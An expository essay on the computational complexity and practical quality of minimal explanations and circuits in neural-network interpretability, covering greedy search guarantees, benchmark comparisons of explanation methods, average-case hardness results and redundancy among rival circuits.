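Single predictions are hard to explain partly because fixing another feature can lower an explanation's score. Averaging the score over all inputs removes this obstacle. For example, suppose the function is x1 OR x2 and the inputs are fair coin flips. On the input (0, 1), fixing x1 at 0 lowers the probability of a "yes" from 3/4 to 1/2. But the global score rises from 5/8 for the empty set to 3/4 for {x1}, because gains on the other inputs outweigh this loss. The paper proves that adding a feature never lowers the global score, whatever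 the distribution.

Deleting features one at a time therefore gives a subset-minimal global explanation. If the distribution is a dataset, this takes polynomial time for any network, because computing the score only requires comparing pairs of examples. The local version of this problem is NP-hard.

The result may not mean much for a small dataset, however. If every example has a different value of x1, then z is always the same example as x, and {x1} has a perfect score for any network, even if x1 is only a serial number.

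### Greedy search with a guarantee

The global contrastive score of a feature set S is the probability that redrawing the features in S, while holding the others fixed, changes the prediction. It equals 1 minus the global score of the remaining features.

If the features are independent, the contrastive score is submodular, meaning that a feature never adds more to a larger set than to a smaller set contained in it. For x1 OR x2, redrawing x1 alone changes the prediction with probability 1/4, and redrawing x2 as well raises this only to 3/8. The score is submodular because each group of features has a non-negative weight, and the score of a contrastive set is the total weight of the groups that share a feature with it. In the example, the groups {x1}, {x2} and {x1, x2} each have weight 1/8. Maximising the score is therefore a weighted form of set cover.

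This gives the greedy method a guarantee. Suppose some set of k features reaches the target score. At every step, at least one of those features closes at least 1/k of the remaining gap, so the best available feature does too. After t steps, the gap is at most (1 − 1/k)^t of the target. Since ln 100 is about 4.6, about 4.6k greedily chosen features (46 when k = 10) are enough to get within 1% of the target. Random sampling can estimate the scores, so the method works for any network up to a small sampling error.

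*Unifying Formal Explanations* gives a ratio proportional to ln |D| for reaching the target exactly, where |D| is the number of examples in the dataset, again assuming independent features. But if features are independent in a dataset, every combination of their values must occur in it, so 20 binary features require at least 2^20 examples, or about a million. Then ln |D| is at least 13.9, while returning all 20 features gives a ratio of at most 20. In general, ln |D| is at least 0.69 times the number of features that vary, so this form of the bound is hardly better than the trivial bound from returning every feature.

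Without independence, the argument about diminishing returns can fail. If x1 alone determines the prediction and x2 is correlated with it, x2 is informative by itself but adds nothing once x1 is known. In an example from the paper, holding x2 raises the global score by 0.08 when nothing else is held and by 0 when x1 is already held.

For sufficient sets, the greedy method is less reliable even with independent features. A group of features contributes to the score only if the set contains the whole group, so a feature can be worthless until others have been added. The paper's ratio therefore has an additional term, which depends on how unevenly the gains are distributed and can make the guarantee useless. Suppose the network outputs x1 XOR x2 and ignores 98 other features, and all inputs are fair coin flips. The smallest perfect explanation is {x1, x2}, but no single feature raises the score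 of the empty set, so a greedy search that starts there may add all 98 irrelevant features first. Deleting features from the full set avoids this problem, because removing x1 or x2 lowers the score from 1 to 1/2.

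## How far from minimal are the results found in practice, and does worst-case hardness explain it?

For large models, nobody knows the size of the smallest explanation or circuit, so nobody knows how far from minimal the published ones are. But in experiments on pictures of handwritten digits, one method's explanations were on average at least 16 times the size of the smallest sets that pass the same test. Computational hardness can't have caused that gap, because another fast method found the smaller sets.

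### Measuring without knowing the minimum

Exhaustive search gives the exact ratio, but only in tiny networks. A computer can test all of the roughly one million subsets of twenty neurons, but the 32,000 edges of GPT-2 Small have 2^32,000 subsets, which is far too many to test.

*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) tests whether a behaviour has only one mechanistic explanation by exhaustively searching the circuits of a small multilayer perceptron that had learned to compute the XOR of two binary inputs. It runs each possible circuit as a separate network, with all other neurons and edges removed, and calls a circuit perfect if it makes no errors. The search found counterexamples to uniqueness.

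A network with four hidden neurons shows how this can happen. Let

h1 = ReLU(x1 − x2), h2 = ReLU(x2 − x1), h3 = ReLU(x1 + x2), h4 = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1),

and let the network predict "yes" if h1 + h2 + h3 − 2h4 is at least 1. This happens exactly when one input is 1 and the other is 0. Of the 16 subsets of hidden neurons, six give the right answer on all four inputs:

- {h1, h2} and {h3, h4};
- {h1, h2, h4}, {h1, h3, h4} and {h2, h3, h4};
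- the full set.

The two smallest circuits share no neurons and compute XOR in different ways. {h1, h2} detects when one input is larger than the other, while {h3, h4} counts the ones and cancels the count when there are two.

With the full list of circuits, we can also measure exactly how well a search method does. One pass of greedy removal can test the four neurons in 24 orders. In 22 of them, it ends with two neurons, the minimum. In the other two, it tests h4 first, keeps it, and then removes h3, which makes h4 superfluous. The resulting circuit has three neurons, 1.5 times the minimum.

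Another option is to build a network around a known circuit and test whether a method recovers it. This measures recovery rather than size, so a method can fail the test even when it returns a circuit of minimum size. That would happen in the network above if a designer had put in h1 and h2, training had added h3 and h4, and the method returned {h3, h4}.

Removing components one at a time can show that a circuit isn't minimal. But a circuit that passes this test is only guaranteed to be locally minimal, which doesn't limit how many times larger it can be than the smallest circuit.

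In larger networks, we can compare methods. If one method explains a prediction with 20 features and another uses 100 under the same test, the second explanation is at least five times the minimum size. The minimum could still be far below 20, and only a lower bound could rule this out. The known ways of computing lower bounds rely on verifiers or exact solvers, which limits them to small networks.

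### Image explanations of very different sizes

Bassan and colleagues ran three existing methods on image classifiers: Anchors, SIS (sufficient input subsets) and a gradient-based search by Fong and Vedaldi. They compared these with networks they had trained to produce their own explanations. They counted an explanation as sufficient if an adversarial attack failed to change the prediction. The attack could change only the pixels outside the explanation, each by up to 0.12.

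Each cell of the table gives the average share of the image included in the explanation, the share of explanations that were sufficient, and the average time per image.

| Method | Digits (MNIST) | Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | Photographs (ImageNet) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchors | 9.0%; 97.5%; 0.1 s | 20.9%; 86.5%; 0.8 s | 20.3%; 88.9%; 119 s |
| SIS | 2.4%; 98.1%; 4 s | 0.9%; 84.6%; 195 s | 0.15%; 77.3%; 262 s |
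| Gradient search | 40.4%; 97.6%; 1 s | 60.7%; 92.4%; 15 s | 79.0%; 90.9%; 267 s |
| Self-explaining network | 1.4%; 99.3%; under 1 ms | 13.0%; 90.4%; under 1 ms | 0.5%; 80.9%; under 1 ms |

For a digit of 784 pixels, gradient search keeps about 316 pixels and SIS about 18. SIS explanations were sufficient for 98.08% of the digits, and for those digits the minimum can't be larger than the SIS explanation. Gradient search may have kept every pixel in the remaining 1.92%. Even then, its explanations for the other digits have more than 16 times as many pixels as those of SIS. The same calculation gives a factor of more than 50 for CIFAR-10 and more than 350 for ImageNet, always for the images on which SIS succeeded. For Anchors it gives about 3 on the digits and 6 on CIFAR-10, and nothing on ImageNet, where SIS failed too often. (This assumes that all three methods explained the same network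 on the same images.)

These factors may reflect the test more than the methods. On the digits, the explanations differ 17-fold in size, but the share that withstood the attack differs by less than one percentage point. Most of these predictions would probably withstand the attack whichever pixels were held fixed, and perhaps even with none fixed. If none had to be fixed, the smallest explanation would be the empty set, and any method that returned even one pixel would have an infinite ratio. An attack that finds no counterexample also doesn't prove that none exists, so some of the SIS explanations may not be sufficient.

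The three methods weren't designed for this test either. When Bassan and colleagues instead set the pixels outside the explanation to zero, the same explanations of digits preserved the prediction in only 17% of cases for gradient search, 16% for Anchors, and 46% for SIS. When those pixels were uniformly random, the figures were between 91% and 94%. Gradient search therefore keeps far more pixels than it needs to withstand the attack, but for a black background it usually keeps the wrong pixels or still too few.

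### Training a network to give short explanations

Bassan and colleagues' own method changes the network instead of the search. The network has two outputs that share their hidden layers. One is the usual prediction and the other is a score between 0 and 1 for each input feature. Features with a score of at least 0.5 form the explanation. During training, the network runs a second time on a masked copy of the input, in which only the features in the explanation are certain to keep their values. Gradient descent then minimises

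prediction error + λ · (mismatch between the two predictions) + ξ · (sum of the scores).

The second term makes the explanation sufficient and the third makes it short. The masking depends on the kind of explanation wanted. For robust explanations, an adversarial attack chooses the values of the features outside the explanation.

The model produces the explanation along with the prediction, so no search is needed afterwards. But each training step takes about twice the computation, and more if it includes attacks. With robust masking, accuracy rose by 0.15 percentage points on the digits, but fell by about 2 points on CIFAR-10 and 4.7 on ImageNet.

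Training did not always make explanations smaller. Bassan and colleagues also tested it on language models that classified film reviews (IMDB) and pairs of sentences (SNLI), using the mask token as the baseline:

| Method | Reviews: share of text kept | Reviews: share sufficient | Sentence pairs: share of text kept | Sentence pairs: share sufficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anchors | 1.1% | 39.6% | 10% | 40.2% |
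| SIS | 22.6% | 97.9% | 12.7% | 49.3% |
| Self-explaining network | 29.0% | 98.1% | 39% | 95.9% |

On the reviews, the self-explaining network kept more text than SIS and was about as reliable. On the sentence pairs, it kept three times as much text as SIS, but its explanations were sufficient almost twice as often. Anchors was the slowest on long texts and reached the ten-minute limit on 20% of the reviews.

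The size of these explanations also depends on the coefficient ξ, a training setting that the researcher chooses. For digits with a zero baseline, the reported setting gives explanations with 24% of the pixels, and the share rises to 50% as ξ approaches zero. Bassan and colleagues suspect that the 50% is just the random half of the pixels whose scores started above 0.5, and that half an image is enough for the prediction.

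These results don't show how close the explanations are to the minimum. The self-explaining network and the ordinary one are different networks, so the smallest explanation may be smaller in one than in the other. With random masking, the self-explaining network's explanations contain only 0.65% of a digit image's pixels, about five, and preserve its prediction 99% of the time. A person would learn nothing from five pixels of a handwritten digit surrounded by noise. The same hidden layers choose the pixels and process the masked image, so the network could have learned during training to mark each digit with its own small group of pixels. The reported size and reliability would then be the same, but the explanation would reveal little about how the network recognises an unmasked digit.

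### Is hardness to blame for oversized results?

Adolfi and colleagues think their theorems help explain experimental results. They point to studies in which circuits were unfaithful, contained superfluous parts, or changed with the method's settings, including hypothesis tests by Shi and colleagues (2024) and pruning experiments by Yu and colleagues (2024). They concede that trained networks might have structure that makes the search easy, but they say the evidence so far is against this.

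Bassan and colleagues say, more cautiously, that such limits don't directly determine how long heuristics take to run, but that many methods scale badly or rely on strong assumptions. Anchors and SIS, for example, may shrink the input first, and SIS may focus on predictions with a wide margin over the other classes.

The proofs alone can't establish whether worst-case hardness explains the results found in practice, because their networks encode graphs or formulas, and nobody has shown that training on images or text produces anything similar. The worst case is at least as hard as any network a researcher will meet, so it gives an upper bound on real-world difficulty. Adolfi and colleagues write that experiments suggest worst-case analysis gives a lower bound, which is backwards if taken literally. The experiments show that certain heuristics fail, but a heuristic can also fail on an easy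 problem, as greedy removal does on the threshold unit.

SIS takes only four seconds per digit, so gradient search doesn't return 17 times as many pixels because small explanations take too long to find. In the larger models of *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, ACDC circuits are far more faithful than EAP-IG circuits of the same size. Both methods are fast, so this difference comes from how they search. Hardness could explain only the part of the excess over minimal size that no fast method removes, and none of these experiments measures that part.

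The digits also have too few pixels for the known proofs to explain a factor of 16. The earlier construction for robust explanations needs 15 separate copies of a formula to exclude every ratio below 16. With 784 features, each copy can have at most 52 variables, and a modern solver normally decides a formula of that size in well under a second. Some other construction might fit a harder problem into 784 features, but the published theorems only describe what happens as the number of features grows.

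The proofs for sufficient circuits explain the observations even less well. They exclude only approximation ratios up to about 1.0012, so they don't explain a circuit with twice as many components as necessary. Worst-case hardness is a better explanation for patching and ablation, where the excluded ratios are large, but the hard networks there also contain thousands of neurons that only check a formula.

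Unfaithful circuits may also result from weak tests, which is a simpler explanation than hardness. Adolfi and colleagues argue that global circuits are harder to find than local ones, and that this partly explains "interpretability illusions", in which a circuit matches the network on the test data but not elsewhere. But such a circuit can pass a weak test even when the right one is easy to find, as {h1} did in the first three-neuron network. In Hadad and colleagues' verification experiments, a stricter test was enough to produce circuits that stayed faithful on slightly changed images.

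More computation often helps. In the same experiments, binary search was the fastest but found the largest circuits, greedy removal took longer and found smaller ones, and the search for blocking sets was the slowest and came closest to the minimum. We would expect this pattern if the problem were hard, but also if binary search were just a crude method.

Exact solvers could provide better evidence for hardness. One could train networks of increasing size on the same task and record how long several solvers take to find a smallest circuit in each network and prove that it is one. If every solver's time doubled with every few added neurons, the problem would look hard on trained networks.

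The theorems do explain why nobody has a fast method that works on every network. Unless P = NP, every fast method must return too large a set on some networks, even after it is improved for one kind of network. It is unknown whether the networks on which a given method fails are ones that people train.

### What "right on nearly all inputs" means

A theorem about rare failures might seem to close this gap. Adolfi and colleagues state that none of their hard problems has a fast algorithm in any of three weaker senses:

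- it always runs in polynomial time and is right on all but a small number of inputs;
- it always runs in polynomial time and is right with high probability;
- it is always right and runs in polynomial time with high probability.

The theorem does not cover typical trained networks, because of how it counts failures. If it did, it would settle the dispute in favour of hardness.

Hemaspaandra and Williams (2012), in *An Atypical Survey of Typical-Case Heuristic Algorithms*, review what is known about the first kind of algorithm. They write each input as a string of n bits and count the strings of each length on which the algorithm is wrong. Ogiwara and Watanabe proved a result that implies that, for an NP-hard problem, this number can't stay below a fixed power of n unless P = NP. (The algorithms here are deterministic, so they make no random choices.)

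A fixed power of n is tiny compared with the number of strings of length n. The table shows this for n = 1,024, where there are 2^1,024 strings.

| Errors allowed at each length n | At n = 1,024 | What such an algorithm for an NP-hard problem would imply |
|---|---|---|
| n³, or any other fixed power | 2^30 | P = NP |
| n^(log n) | 2^100 | every problem in NP has a quasi-polynomial algorithm |
| one string in a trillion | about 2^984 | nothing, as far as these theorems go |

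The theorems do not rule out an algorithm that is wrong on only one input in a trillion, because it would still make exponentially many errors. Such an algorithm would be accurate enough for engineering. Buhrman and Hitchcock later extended the result by showing that the polynomial hierarchy would collapse if an algorithm's error count stayed below 2^(n^ε) for every ε > 0. An algorithm that fails once in a trillion inputs makes more errors than that, so the stronger result does not rule it out either.

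The theorems also don't establish which inputs an algorithm will get wrong. Suppose people have trained a billion networks. An algorithm could fail on only those networks, making just a billion errors, or it could be right on all of them and still fail on exponentially many networks that no one will ever build.

The number of errors an algorithm makes also depends on how the input is encoded. Any NP-complete problem stays NP-complete if each instance of k bits must be followed by k² + 2 ones. An instance of 100 bits then becomes 10,102 bits long, and the correct answer for almost every string of that length is "no" because the string lacks the required form. An algorithm that always answers "no" is therefore wrong on at most 2^100 of the 2^10,102 strings. Hemaspaandra and Williams use this padding to show that some NP-complete problems have trivial algorithms with very few errors, and they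 admit that it exposes a weakness in counting errors.

The same theorems apply to a solver with a time limit. If every answer it gives is correct and it otherwise reports failure, the inputs it leaves unanswered count as its errors. So unless P = NP, a solver for smallest circuits that stops after polynomially many steps must leave more than polynomially many networks of some sizes unanswered, though these networks may again be rare.

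These results concern exact answers to yes/no questions, such as whether a patch with at most k neurons exists, but a gap reduction extends them to approximation. Suppose a fast algorithm found nearly smallest patches except on polynomially many networks of each size. The size of its patch would then show whether a formula is satisfiable, unless the network built from the formula was one of the exceptions. A single question, whether this network is an exception, would therefore be enough to decide satisfiability. Ogiwara and Watanabe proved that if a fixed number of questions about such a sparse set of strings is enough to solve an NP-hard problem, then P = NP. So unless P = NP, no fast algorithm can find nearly smallest patches on all but polynomially many networks of each size.

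In the second sense, the probability comes from the algorithm's own coin flips, so the algorithm must have a high chance of being right on every network. If such an algorithm existed for an NP-hard problem, every problem in NP would have one. Most theorists believe that P = BPP, meaning that randomness doesn't add much power here. If they are right, such an algorithm would again imply P = NP. An algorithm that is always right and usually fast is no easier to get, because stopping it when it exceeds its usual time makes it always fast and usually right.

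For the proof, Adolfi and colleagues refer to the reasoning in *Creating Teams of Simple Agents for Specified Tasks* (2022), an earlier paper of Wareham's on designing groups of simple robots. That paper warns against reading too much into such results, because they hold "in general" and the problems may become tractable under further restrictions. It recommends looking for restrictions under which the hardness proofs fail, such as limits on the structure of the robots' environment. For neural networks, the corresponding question is whether training ever produces the structures that the proofs rely on.

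### Lessons from satisfiability

Satisfiability is hard in theory but often manageable in practice. Standard solvers handle many large formulas from industry, and helped to check parts of Intel's Core i7 processor. Yet Hemaspaandra and Williams point out that the same solvers take exponential time on random formulas with a suitable number of clauses. Average instances are therefore no better a guide to practice than the worst ones, evidently because the formulas engineers write are very different from random ones. Studying networks with random weights could mislead us about trained networks in the same way.

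Hemaspaandra and Williams suggest that practical formulas may be easy to solve because they are compressible. A formula that describes a processor repeats the same patterns for each of the processor's similar parts, so a short program can generate it. Some neural networks are also regular in this way. For example, a convolutional network applies the same weights at every position in an image, so its description can be much shorter than a list of all its connections.

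But compressibility alone doesn't make a problem easy. Deciding whether a formula is satisfiable, given only a small circuit that generates it, is complete for NEXP, the class of problems whose solutions can be checked in exponential time. Part of this difficulty comes from measuring running time against the size of the circuit, when the formula itself can be exponentially longer. But even an algorithm that ran in time quasi-polynomial in the formula's length, for all highly compressible formulas, would solve every NEXP problem in exponential time, which few theorists think is possible.

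There are also simple, compressible formulas that are hard for solvers. The pigeonhole formulas state that n + 1 pigeons fit into n holes with no two sharing a hole. They are extremely repetitive and obviously false, but resolution, the proof method behind most solvers, needs exponentially long proofs to refute them. Solvers therefore struggle without special techniques for exploiting the symmetry. A regular network could be hard for a given circuit search in the same way, until someone adapts the search to that regularity.

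The second suggestion is that practical formulas are close to special cases with fast algorithms. Similarly, a network might behave almost like a linear unit near the input being explained. Ranking the features would then find a smallest explanation, or one close to it. Adolfi and colleagues recommend studying trained weights for such structure, to find out when the search is easy and to design algorithms that exploit the structure.

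According to Hemaspaandra and Williams, the best satisfiability solvers combine many others and are trained to pick the one that suits a given formula. Combining methods would also work for local circuits and baseline explanations, which are quick to check. A researcher can run several methods, discard the results that fail the check and keep the smallest of the rest. The image experiments suggest that this could help a lot, since the sizes of the methods' results differ by a factor of 17 or more.

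### Redundancy and rival circuits

Adolfi and colleagues discuss one reason circuits might be easier to find in trained networks than in the worst case. If many circuits can produce the same behaviour, a heuristic is more likely to find one. But each of them is a possible explanation, and the researcher has no obvious reason to prefer the one the heuristic found.

Suppose a behaviour needs three neurons with different roles in a network of 1,000. There are about 166 million ways to choose three neurons. If only one neuron can fill each role, a random guess succeeds about once in 166 million tries. If ten neurons can fill each role, 1,000 of the choices work, and a random guess succeeds about once in 166,000 tries. All 1,000 circuits have the minimum size, so we can't choose between them by size.

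Greedy removal does even better here. It always ends with three neurons, one in each role, whatever order it tests them in. Redundancy helps because interchangeable neurons are equally good. In the threshold unit, one large component can replace 99 small ones, and greedy removal may keep the 99. Redundancy therefore makes small circuits easy to find if the alternatives have similar numbers of components, but can make them easy to miss if those numbers differ a lot.

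Redundancy also limits what we can infer about the whole network from a small circuit. Ablating the three neurons that greedy removal found would not change the behaviour, because nine others can fill each role. Stopping the behaviour requires ablating all ten neurons for any one role, so the smallest ablation set has ten neurons, while the smallest sufficient circuit has three.

In the four-neuron XOR network, the circuit {h1, h2} is also misleading because it computes XOR without h4, which makes h4 look unimportant. But removing h4 from the full network makes it output "yes" on (1, 1), because nothing then cancels h3. Someone who used {h1, h2} to predict the effect of removing h4 would be wrong, even though the circuit is correct on every input and has the minimum size.

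*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* divides a mechanistic explanation into what algorithm the network uses and where in the network it runs. In the example with ten neurons per role, the 1,000 circuits differ only in where the algorithm runs, so a researcher who wants to know the algorithm could accept any of them. The six-component network of Hadad and colleagues has five subset-minimal circuits. One reads x2 directly, and the other four recover it by combining x1 with x1 ⊕ x2. Requiring the minimum size picks out the direct one. But the XOR network has two smallest circuits, which differ in both algorithm and location, so even a search method that always found a smallest circuit could return either of two different accounts of how the network works.
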